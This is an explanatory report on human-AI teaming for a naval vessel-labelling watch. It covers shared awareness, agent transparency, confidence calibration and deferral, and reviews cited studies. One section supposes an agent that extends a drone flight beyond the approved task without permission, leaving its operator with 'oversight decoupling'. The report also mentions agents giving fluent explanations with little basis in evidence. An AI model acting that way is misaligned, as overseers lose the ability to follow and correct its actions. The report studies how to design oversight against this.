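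The figure of 20 may be too low. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have called normal, or about one in 4,300. The cancer counts are small, and some radiologists may have switched to their usual program for doubtful cases. But such a difference would also be expected if the word "normal" made people look less carefully.

A commander could collect similar figures before letting the agent label vessels alone. For several watches, the operator would label every vessel while the software secretly recorded which ones the agent would have labelled without her. The commander could then count how many of the agent's errors she had corrected among those vessels, and decide how many checks are worth making to avoid missing one hostile ship. Unlike a tumour, an opponent can learn which ships the agent calls friendly, so the operator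 should keep checking a random sample of those ships after the agent takes over.

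## Give the person and the agent a shared picture of the situation

A handover rule determines whether the operator or the agent handles a vessel, but it doesn't pass on what the agent has already found out about that vessel or what the operator heard on the radio a minute ago. The operator has only eight seconds per vessel, so she can't take in all the information. Shared situational awareness only requires them to have the same understanding of the information they both need, so a designer has to work out what that information is.

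### List what each party must know

The National Academies committee notes that human-factors researchers have established methods for finding out what someone in a given role must be aware of, and have used them in military aviation and command. The designer lists what the operator and the agent must each perceive, understand and predict, then marks the items that appear on both lists.

As an invented example, suppose vessel 23's transponder signal disappears in minute five. The vessel already has four suspicious features, so it is labelled "uncertain". If the crew switched the transponder off, that is a fifth suspicious feature, and the label changes to "suspect". But if the signal disappeared because a receiver on shore failed, the reading is simply missing and is not evidence against the vessel.

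| | Only the operator needs | Both need | Only the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The radio traffic in the area | When the signal stopped, the last known position and the other six features | The signal strength at each receiver |
| Comprehend | Why a fishing crew might hide its position | Whether the silence means "switched off" or "missing" | How often it has mislabelled silent vessels |
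| Project | What the commander will do about a suspect | Where the vessel could be at the next reading, and who will relabel it then | Which search pattern would find the vessel soonest |

The entry most likely to cause trouble is the one for what a vessel's silence means. The operator and the agent can both see a silent vessel on their shared map, while she thinks its reading is missing and the agent has recorded it as "off". The map wouldn't reveal this disagreement.

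The middle column also changes during the watch. If the operator hears over the radio that a receiver has failed, the agent needs that information because it changes the label. If an item in one of the outer columns would change how the other party acts, the interface needs a quick way to pass it on, such as a button that marks a reading "receiver fault".

The operator and the agent can agree and still be wrong. If they depend on the same broken receiver, they may both conclude that the crew switched off the transponder. The committee also warns that an adversary can manipulate the data flowing into a system. A shared item that could change a label should therefore show where it came from, so that the operator can look for an independent source.

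### What the agent should show

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model is a guide to what an agent should show its operator. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory. They define transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model has three levels, illustrated here with an invented message about the drone:

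- *Level 1, actions*: the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. "Sending the drone to vessel 23."
- *Level 2, reasons*: its reasoning and the constraints it considered. "Vessel 23 is the silent vessel closest to the convoy, and the drone has fuel for one trip."
- *Level 3, predictions*: the expected outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty. "Arrival in six minutes, with a 70% chance of finding the vessel."

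Endsley's three levels of awareness build on each other, but an operator doesn't always need all three levels of transparency. Chen and colleagues think the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. They also say that more transparency shouldn't always raise trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Higher trust alone therefore doesn't show that a display works. Researchers also have to show that people accept the agent's good suggestions and reject its bad ones.

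### Experiments on transparency

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that used the model. In one, Selkowitz and colleagues asked people to watch a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. In another, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes.

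The third programme studied an agent that planned missions for a group of uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, by Mercado and colleagues, the agent recommended a first and second choice of plan for every mission, and the participant chose between them. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions.

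| Agent | What the display added | Awareness or accuracy | Workload and speed | Trust and reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic mule | Actions, then reasons, then predictions, then uncertainty | Predictions improved comprehension and projection; uncertainty brought no further gain | No difference in workload | Highest trust with predictions |
| Mission planner, first study | Actions, then reasons, then predictions with uncertainty | Best with everything shown | No extra workload or delay | Best match between accepting advice and its being right with everything shown |
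| Mission planner, second study | Actions and reasons, then predictions, then uncertainty | Best with everything shown | No extra workload, but slower responses | Trust in the agent's analysis rose |
| Convoy adviser, first study | No reason, then a reason, then a reason and the age of the information | Best with the reason alone | No extra workload from the reason | Least complacency with the reason alone |
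| Convoy adviser, second study | The same messages, with details of both routes | No clear benefit from reasons | Not reported in the review | Reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency |

The convoy studies suggest that information shouldn't be added just because it is available. The message "Dense fog ahead" helped people judge RoboLeader's suggestion. When the message also gave the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", people performed about as poorly as with no reason at all, yet reported more trust than with the simpler message. Wright and colleagues' participants may have found the age hard to interpret, since fog can clear in an hour. On the maritime watch, a message such as "position too old to use" would probably be better than a bare time, which the operator would have to interpret.

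The review also cites a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues that is closer to the maritime task, because its participants used an automated classifier to identify targets. They classified more targets correctly when they saw how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but they took longer and had a higher workload. An operator with eight seconds per vessel may not have that extra time. The display could also show the agent's confidence in each label, but operators can misread a confidence score too.

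Overall, the experiments support showing predictions, but the evidence has limits. In the mule study, the choice of display explained only about 6% of the variation in awareness scores. The reviewers were extending the SAT model themselves, and the participants in the planning studies were college students. No display showed actions and predictions without reasons, so the experiments didn't test whether the short version for emergencies works.

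### What the agent must know about the person

Information also has to flow from the operator to the agent. An agent that can't detect that she is dealing with a possible attack may interrupt her with a question about a fishing boat. It needs to know at least three things about her:

- *Her goals.* If the convoy changes course, a different group of vessels becomes urgent, and the agent should rank the drone's targets accordingly.
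- *Her attention.* The software can record which vessel she has selected and which labels she has opened. An open label is only weak evidence that she has understood it.
- *Her workload.* A queue of changed vessels and slow responses suggest that she can't take another deferral.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* expands the SAT model to cover this reverse flow. Both parties share their goals, reasons and predictions, and the person has privileged access to the agent's decision process. For instance, the agent may reject a drone route because of a storm when the operator has heard that the storm has passed. If the display shows the storm as a reason, she can tell the agent to ignore it. Otherwise, she might not realise that she knows something the agent doesn't.

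The robotic mule's display also showed the mule's estimate of what its human teammates were doing. On the maritime watch, a line such as "operator is handling vessel 12" would let the operator correct the agent's estimate before it acts on a mistake.

Nobody yet knows how much a shared picture helps. The National Academies committee lists it as an open question whether an AI system performs better when it has information about the operator's state. The committee also asks how to help people understand the changes in the system's behaviour that result from this information. For example, if an agent stops asking questions because it has classified an operator as busy, she may think it has no uncertainty to report.

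### The agent-teaming model

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, combine both directions in one framework. They object that most models attribute situational awareness only to people and treat the machine as part of the situation people must be aware of. In ATSA, the person and the AI system each have a mental model that directs their actions. Those actions explore or change the world, and the results update the mental model.

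A team cycle connects the person's cycle with the agent's and has three components. *Teaming understanding* is their common view of the team, the task and how to communicate. *Teaming control* covers who does what and how each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The *world* is the environment they share, including equipment and interfaces. Knowledge and actions pass between the individuals and the team through what Gao and colleagues call the *transactive part*.

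For vessel 23, the radio call changes the operator's mental model. When she presses "receiver fault", that knowledge passes through the transactive part and the team's common view becomes "reading missing". Teaming control then assigns the drone to look at the vessel, and the image updates both individual models. If she never presses the button, the team's view stays wrong even though her own awareness is excellent. The framework is useful because it draws a designer's attention to this exchange.

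Gao and colleagues draw on the theory of distributed awareness, which holds that team members need compatible views of a situation and exchange only what the others can use. They contrast this with Endsley's shared awareness, in which members have the same view. The practical difference is small, because Endsley asks for the same view only where members' needs overlap. The National Academies committee explicitly says that AI systems need awareness of the world, themselves and others, although Gao and colleagues say its requirements cover only the human side.

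ATSA remains a proposal. Gao and colleagues claim that a team's performance won't decline, whatever happens to its internal processes, as long as the team maintains teaming understanding and teaming control. This claim will be hard to test until somebody can measure understanding and control separately from performance.

### Two ways to measure awareness

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation, ask the participant what is happening, and compare the answers with the simulator's record. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) used SAGAT in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, a study in which 60 people each played a surveillance game, flying one aircraft while an AI agent flew another. The researchers paused each four-minute round three times, and each participant answered 48 questions over four rounds.

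Awareness scores were similar whether people had read about the agent, practised with it or done neither. But the test included questions about where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken, which mostly test perception. Bowers and colleagues used a separate quiz to ask what the agent would do in particular situations. A designer who wants to know whether operators can predict the agent needs to include such questions in the frozen-screen test too.

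In the Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QUASA), participants judge whether statements such as "vessel 23's transponder was on when the watch ended" are true or false, and rate their confidence in each answer. Researchers calculate the share of correct answers and a calibration bias, which is positive if people are overconfident. The bias matters because an operator who is wrong may check again if unsure, but probably won't if certain.

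SAGAT measures awareness during the task, but it interrupts the work and requires a simulation that can be paused. Schulze and colleagues asked their QUASA questions after each scenario, which avoids interruptions but makes the score depend on memory as well as awareness. Someone guessing on true-or-false questions would get half of them right on average, so a score of 0.60 is only slightly better than chance.

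Either method measures *shared* awareness only if the tester also asks the agent the same questions or finds its answers in its records. Suppose the operator and the agent give the same answer to eight of ten questions, but one of those eight is wrong. They agree on 80% of the questions but share a correct view of only 70%. The shared error may be the most dangerous one because neither has a reason to question it.

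### The baseline study of the maritime watch

Schulze and colleagues recruited 39 people at Université Laval in Quebec and excluded four low outliers, which probably makes the averages look a little better. Of the remaining 35, nearly 89% were students. Each completed a 12-minute training scenario with the rules in view, then three 12-minute scenarios from memory, in varying order.

| | Training | Damaged sensors | Blockade | Infiltration |
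|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vessels labelled correctly | 82.5% | 79.6% | 77.0% | 84.9% |
| Suspect vessels labelled suspect | 72.7% | 71.4% | 59.6% | 74.8% |
| "Suspect" labels that were right | 89.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 93.2% |
| Friendly vessels labelled friendly | 97.8% | 97.5% | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| QUASA accuracy | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| QUASA calibration bias | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

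Average labelling accuracy was 80.8%, but participants missed 25% to 40% of the suspect vessels. They rarely called a suspect vessel "friendly". Their typical mistake was to choose a label one step too mild, calling a suspect vessel "uncertain" or an uncertain one "friendly". Schulze and colleagues call this strategy conservative because it avoids exaggerating threats, but for a team guarding a convoy, underestimating a threat is more dangerous than exaggerating one.

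Alternatively, a participant may have labelled a vessel correctly and then failed to notice when its features became more suspicious. The old label would then be too mild, even though the participant never made a lenient judgement. Schulze and colleagues recorded how long people took to respond to such changes, but they haven't reported the results yet.

The operator needs different help depending on which of the two explanations is right. In the next phase, the agent's recommendation will appear when she selects a vessel. That could correct a lenient judgement, but it can't help with a vessel she never selects again. If unnoticed changes are the main problem, an alert that a label may be out of date would be more useful than a recommendation.

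QUASA accuracy was only slightly better than guessing, and participants were overconfident on average in every scenario. The best awareness score came from the blockade, where labelling was worst. That reversal could be due to chance, since awareness didn't differ significantly between scenarios, but it is a reason not to treat probe scores as a substitute for performance. (The paper's p-value for this comparison, 0.89, doesn't fit its test statistic, which would give about 0.39. Neither value indicates a difference.)

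Workload averaged 258 on a scale up to 500, and self-confidence averaged 74 out of 100. Neither differed significantly between scenarios, which Schulze and colleagues take to mean that the scenarios are well matched, but 35 people may be too few to detect a modest difference. Labelling accuracy did differ, and was higher in the infiltration scenario than in the damaged-sensor or blockade scenarios. Later phases should therefore compare results within each scenario, because an easier scenario could otherwise make the agent look more helpful than it is.

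### Cognitive Shadow's model of its own reliability

This phase was meant to test the simulation and collect data for training Cognitive Shadow, a decision-support toolkit whose developers include researchers at the defence company Thales. The phase involved no AI assistance, so it can't show that Cognitive Shadow or its self-assessment benefits anyone.

The program learns from people's decisions using a method called *policy capturing*. It can recommend a decision in advance or only point out when the person departs from their usual pattern, and it adjusts its models when users give feedback. A model built this way can outperform the person it copies if it applies their usual rule without their lapses.

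The second model, called a *meta-model*, predicts how reliable the recommendations are. To take an invented example, it might learn that the recommendations are often wrong when a vessel's transponder is off but intelligence reports describe the vessel as harmless.

A program trained on the baseline data to capture the participants' policy may learn to label vessels too mildly, because the participants were mostly students and their errors weren't random. If the meta-model then judged recommendations by whether participants would agree with them, it would rate these mild labels as reliable. The simulation records the true label of every vessel, so the developers can avoid this problem by scoring the recommendations against the true labels. They would often have no such record on a real watch.

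### When the agent changes its own plans

The maritime agent's task stays the same throughout the watch, but other agents set and revise their own plans. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that shared awareness may fail to stabilise a team with such an agent. Theories of team awareness assume that repeated exchanges bring members' views closer together. Lou and colleagues think this depends on the agent's behaviour staying within known bounds, and they give three reasons why newer agents may not stay within them.

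An agent based on a language model can change course in the middle of a task, perhaps faster than a person can follow. It can produce fluent explanations that have little basis in evidence. Its priorities can shift between tasks, for example after an update or a change in its memory. Repeated exchanges can make these problems worse, because the agent learns from responses that its own earlier output influenced, and the person and the agent may then settle on the same mistake.

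Suppose the operator approves a drone flight to vessel 23. On the way, the agent notices a second silent vessel and extends the flight to inspect both. The operator and the agent still agree on where the drone and every ship are. But she expects the drone back in minute 11, and the agent now plans to bring it back in minute 16. Lou and colleagues would say that the two lack *projection congruence*, which means expecting similar futures and giving competing goals similar weight. They call it *oversight decoupling* when a person shares the agent's view of the current situation but has lost track of how it is deciding what to do next.

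A reply based on Endsley's approach is that projection has always been part of her definition, so two parties who expect the drone back at different times lack shared awareness of something they both need to know. The National Academies committee, which uses her definitions, says the information both parties must keep up to date includes current goals, plans and assignments, which need active maintenance when roles shift. On this view, oversight decoupling occurs because the designer left the agent's plan out of the middle column.

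The reply is right about the definition, and Lou and colleagues themselves keep Endsley's three levels and call shared awareness necessary. But the reply doesn't solve the practical problem. If the agent revises its plan ten times a minute, no display can keep the operator up to date. If an update changes how the agent weighs fuel against speed, there may be no revised plan to show her until the agent acts. Even if she knows exactly what the drone will do, she also needs the authority and time to stop it.

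Lou and colleagues therefore recommend checkpoints where an agent would need new permission, for example before it extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to another system. The detour to the second vessel would require such permission. The operator then has less to follow, because the agent can adjust the drone's path freely but can't change the purpose of the flight without her permission.

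A shared picture can also go out of date without any change of plan. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record may persist after its significance has changed. If somebody repairs the shore receiver in minute nine, the note "receiver fault" may remain in the system. The agent would then treat the next silent vessel as a missing reading, when in fact its crew had switched off the transponder. Such notes should expire after a set time or a specified event.

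Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, gradually loses it and has to rebuild it. They based the cycle on earlier research, qualitative studies of two teams and their own work with agents, and they haven't tested it prospectively. They also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which giving agents files of background information raised costs without generally improving their success. Storing more context is therefore unlikely to maintain a team's shared understanding by itself.

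Lou and colleagues' paper is a commentary that proposes research questions, so the dispute is still open. Researchers could investigate it by letting an agent revise the drone's plan at different rates and freezing the screen to ask operators where the drone will go next. If operators who answer correctly still let harmful plans proceed, awareness isn't enough and the team needs checkpoints. If mainly those who answer wrongly let harmful plans proceed, Endsley's approach explains the failure, and a better display of the agent's plan may prevent it.

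## Show the agent's confidence and test the joint decisions

When the agent recommends a label for a vessel, the operator can accept it or keep her own. A confidence value beside the recommendation can help her choose, but only if it tends to be lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones and she responds to the difference. Finding out whether the display leads to better labels requires a test with operators.

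### A less accurate agent can be the better adviser

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated how accurate a person could be if she made the best possible use of an agent's confidence. In their simplest model, she is right with the same probability q on every case, and the agent is right with an average probability p. She follows the agent when its confidence is high enough to make it more accurate than she is, and otherwise keeps her own answer. Their joint accuracy is then

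q × [p × Φ(r) + (1 − p) × Φ(r + d)] + p × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit q − logit p)/d − d/2. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit q is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). The distance d shows how far the agent's confidence on right answers lies above its confidence on wrong ones, in standard deviations, and AUROC equals Φ(d/√2). The first square bracket is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer. The last term counts the cases in which she follows the agent and it is right.

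Suppose the operator is right about 70% of vessels and could work with either of two agents (all the inputs are invented).

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy alone | 75% | 65% |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Out of 100 vessels, she keeps her own label on | 22, and is right about 15 | 44, and is right about 31 |
| She follows the agent on | 78, and it is right about 61 | 56, and it is right about 51 |
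| Joint accuracy | 76% | 82% |

Agent C's confidence adds almost nothing, since following the agent every time would already give 75% accuracy. Agent D is less accurate than the operator, but she can use its confidence to tell which 44 vessels to label herself. Li and Steyvers call such a case an inversion.

Inversions depend on the person knowing something useful. If the operator could only guess among the three labels, she would be right a third of the time, and the formula would give a joint accuracy of 75% with agent C and 69% with agent D. Her errors must also fall on different vessels from the agent's. In the model, she correctly labels 70% even of the vessels that agent D doubts. If fog confuses them both and she correctly labels only 55% of those, joint accuracy with agent D drops to 75%. Li and Steyvers also assume that she knows how accurate the agent is at each confidence level,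 and they count all errors as equally bad.

A buyer may not face this choice often. Li and Steyvers also examined 102 variants of open-source language models, and on one benchmark the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.84, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too.

They tested the theory on 110 people, who watched coloured dots move for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. An AI assistant then showed its answer and confidence, and participants could revise theirs. Each person worked with one of five assistants for 100 trials and saw the right answer after every trial. The last column below gives the formula's result for each group's averages.

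| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People with the 55% assistant did significantly better than those with the first three 66% assistants, so inversions do occur with real people. But an AUROC of 0.99 is far above 0.64, the best that Kaddour and colleagues measured in coding agents. With an AUROC of 0.76, people finished only three points above the AI alone. Participants could also learn from seeing the right answer after every trial, which an operator at sea rarely gets to do.

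In the perspective article *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of discrimination will probably be critical for deciding when to trust an AI system. They worry that people often trust an answer more when the system reports high confidence, even if the system is inaccurate. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for the AUROC as well as the accuracy, measured on vessels like the ones the team will face.

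### How people read confidence

An agent based on a language model may express its confidence in words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long since overtaken by newer ones. Participants saw each answer with an explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

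Those hidden probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. With ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the answers' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People might overestimate a model less on a more ordinary mix of questions.

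In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People understood the wording and adjusted their estimates. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

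Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's hidden confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Much like the guessing operator, most of them could see that the model was unsure but didn't know enough to give a better answer. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

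Displaying confidence as a number doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI system's answer alone, with an explanation, or with its probability for every option. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Besides accuracy, they measured *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced with the right one.

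On visual puzzles, people without AI got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities was the most accurate and recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, but the differences between the groups with AI could be due to chance. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, no better than the 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, and people who saw them recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, perhaps because a reader can check a verbal argument step by step. Each group had only 20 people, so both results need repeating.

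Cohen and colleagues also calculated how participants' scores on the visual puzzles would have changed if software had applied a rule to the AI's probabilities. The software would accept the AI's answer if the top option was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise keep the participant's answer. This rule would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the participants, who saw the same probabilities. Because the calculation was done after the experiment, it may overstate the rule's accuracy, but it suggests that people left much of the information unused.

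On the maritime watch, the agent's labels come from a simple count, so a sensible display to test first is a score with a short reason the operator can check, such as "55%, transponder reading missing". She has eight seconds, and a paragraph of explanation might only make her more confident.

### Learning to correct a biased score

An operator who works with the same agent for weeks may learn how often it is right when it reports 70% confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this kind of learning in 200 people. In each of 50 trials, a participant saw an AI system's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The AI was right half the time and the task gave no other clues, so people could improve only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

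| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People quickly corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence, but many never mastered the reversed scale. In the reversed-scale group, 44% were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

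Li and Steyvers model a participant's belief about the AI's accuracy as

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of reported confidence

where b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each trial, the participant adjusts both in proportion to her surprise, which is the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy she expected. People began by treating a reported 50% as about 65%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 on average, which turns a reported 50% into about 13%. To master the reversed scale, people had to make w negative. Those who failed ended with w near zero, so they had learned to ignore the confidence but not to invert it.

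These conditions favour learning, because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. An agent with an AUROC of 0.6 would give an operator much noisier evidence to learn from, and she may never find out whether a label was right. She might also have to start learning again after each update to the agent. Developers should therefore still recalibrate the confidence score before she sees it.

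The reversed scale resembles the earlier example of hostile ships disguised as rescue vessels, where the agent was most confident about the labels it got wrong. Nearly half of the participants couldn't adapt to such a reversal even with immediate feedback and no other work, so a team shouldn't rely on its operator to notice one during a watch.

### What to say about a deferral

When the agent defers vessel 17, the screen could show the deferral, the agent's tentative label, both or neither. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) varied these two pieces of information in experiments with conservation data. They found that what people were shown significantly affected how accurately they judged the deferred cases.

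A common shortcut in research on deferral is to collect separate answers from people and from an AI system, then calculate how a team would have performed. This assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would any other, but the results of Bondi and colleagues contradict that. The operator's accuracy q in the handover rule should therefore be measured on vessels she received with the actual deferral message on her screen.

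*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, reports that withholding unreliable AI predictions partly protected treatment decisions from the AI's errors. But when clinicians learned that the AI was abstaining, they made significantly more false negatives, missing cases they were supposed to catch. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

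On the watch, the equivalent error is letting a suspect vessel pass as friendly. "No recommendation" could sound reassuring, so a better message might be "cannot rule out suspect: two readings missing". Nobody has tested that wording, and it could produce too many false alarms. Testers should compare several messages and count missed suspects separately from other errors.

### The operator's confidence in herself

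An operator deciding whether to follow the agent also has to judge how likely she is to be right without it. In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle experiments, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. That is sensible if the confident people are right, but participants in the maritime baseline study were overconfident in their answers about the situation in every scenario.

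AI assistance may make this worse. According to Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rely more on generative AI detect fewer of its errors without becoming less confident, and that greater AI literacy is associated with less accurate self-assessment. If that holds for naval operators, a course on how the agent works would not be enough to correct their overconfidence.

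People do keep some insight into their own decisions. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants with guidance from an AI system had an average meta-d′ of 0.13, and those with human guidance had 0.09. Both averages were only slightly above zero, which would mean no insight.

Improving the operator's self-knowledge should help for the same reason as improving the agent's. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports from image-classification data that joint decisions can improve when either partner's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) notes that calibrating people's self-confidence can improve a team's performance but doesn't eliminate overreliance. During a practice watch, the operator could give a label and a confidence before seeing the agent's advice, then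 learn how often she was right at each confidence level.

### What a calibrated score leaves out

Even if the operator and the agent are both well calibrated, she may not be able to combine their judgments correctly. In an invented example, the agent gives each of 200 vessels a 70% chance of being harmless, and 140 of them are. The operator has hailed all of them by radio. Of the 100 that answered convincingly, 95 are harmless, and of the 100 that didn't, 45 are. The agent's 70% is perfectly calibrated across all the vessels, but it is 25 points too low for those that answered convincingly and 25 points too high for the rest. If the operator doesn't know that the agent can't hear the radio, she may also assume that its 70% already takes each vessel's response into account.

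*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this matters in practice. It cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to perform better when the AI's confidence was skewed than when it was calibrated. Cao and colleagues found that confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez attribute such results to the extra information people have, and argue that the agent's confidence score should be calibrated separately at each level of the person's own confidence.

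In the radio example, the operator would enter her confidence first. The display would then show 95% when she is sure a vessel is harmless and 45% when she has doubts. Entering her confidence takes some of her eight seconds, and the method requires enough past cases at every combination of her confidence and the agent's. It also fails if her confidence doesn't reflect what she heard.

Handing the case over instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral system needs enough information about its members to identify where each is better. If the operator's advantage comes from the radio, software without radio access can't identify the vessels she would judge better. It can only use her average accuracy, so it will keep some vessels she would have judged correctly and send her others she can't judge.

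Software can also merge the two opinions. Kerrigan and colleagues' method multiplies the agent's probability for each label by how often the operator gives her answer when that label is correct, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. Suppose the agent gives a ship a 30% chance of being hostile, and the operator calls it hostile. If she says "hostile" for 80% of hostile ships and 10% of harmless ones (invented figures), the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for hostile and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for harmless. The merged probability that the ship is hostile is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%.

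This calculation assumes that her errors are independent of the agent's once the true label is fixed. A disguise that fools both would violate this assumption. Nalisnick and colleagues also show that the result doesn't preserve the person's calibration. The software receives her label but not how certain she is, so it treats a guess and a confident identification the same.

A theorem by Peng and colleagues, which Nalisnick and colleagues call a no-free-lunch result, is more general. Given calibrated confidences from two or more predictors, no fixed rule for combining them can guarantee a result at least as good as the worse predictor, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same one. An invented set of 400 vessels shows how an apparently sensible rule can fail. Each row contains 100 vessels:

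| Agent's confidence | Operator's confidence | Agent right | Operator right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 60% | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 60% | 80% | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 60% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All vessels | | 280 (70%) | 280 (70%) | 250 (62.5%) |

Both parties are calibrated. The agent is right about 160 of the 200 vessels it rates at 80% and 120 of the 200 it rates at 60%, and so is the operator. Yet following whoever is more confident is less accurate than following either party alone. Following the less confident party would be right 77.5% of the time here, but would do badly on most other sets of vessels.

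The theorem implies that separate calibration tests of the agent and the operator can't guarantee a good joint result, so somebody has to record both their decisions on the same vessels. The theorem doesn't predict that a particular team will fail in this way.

### Do teams beat their best member?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues was for some time the main benchmark for this question. Tsim and Gutoreva cite it when they report that researchers have rarely observed complementarity, where a team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Many of the systems studied before 2024 were weaker than today's, but a stronger agent makes complementarity harder to achieve because it leaves fewer errors for a person to correct.

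In a more recent study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, science, long documents and the detection of deception, and more than 420 people answered them. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI system, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time.

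Software then chose between the human and AI answers using the calibrated confidence of both. Its best accuracy was 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone, or about four more right answers. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect choices would have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions, and on the deception tasks its AUROC was about 0.50.

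Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People mostly adopted right answers that the AI already had, so seeing both answers did little to help them catch its errors.

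Splitting questions into smaller parts and giving people the doubtful ones raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by 41.7 points on advanced science questions and made no difference on deception tasks. In one kind of deception task, the software turned the gardening advice in a conversation into subtasks, but created none to check whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously.

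The study can't show whether the small overall gain is real. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The participants were members of the public rather than naval operators, who might correct more of an agent's errors in their own field.

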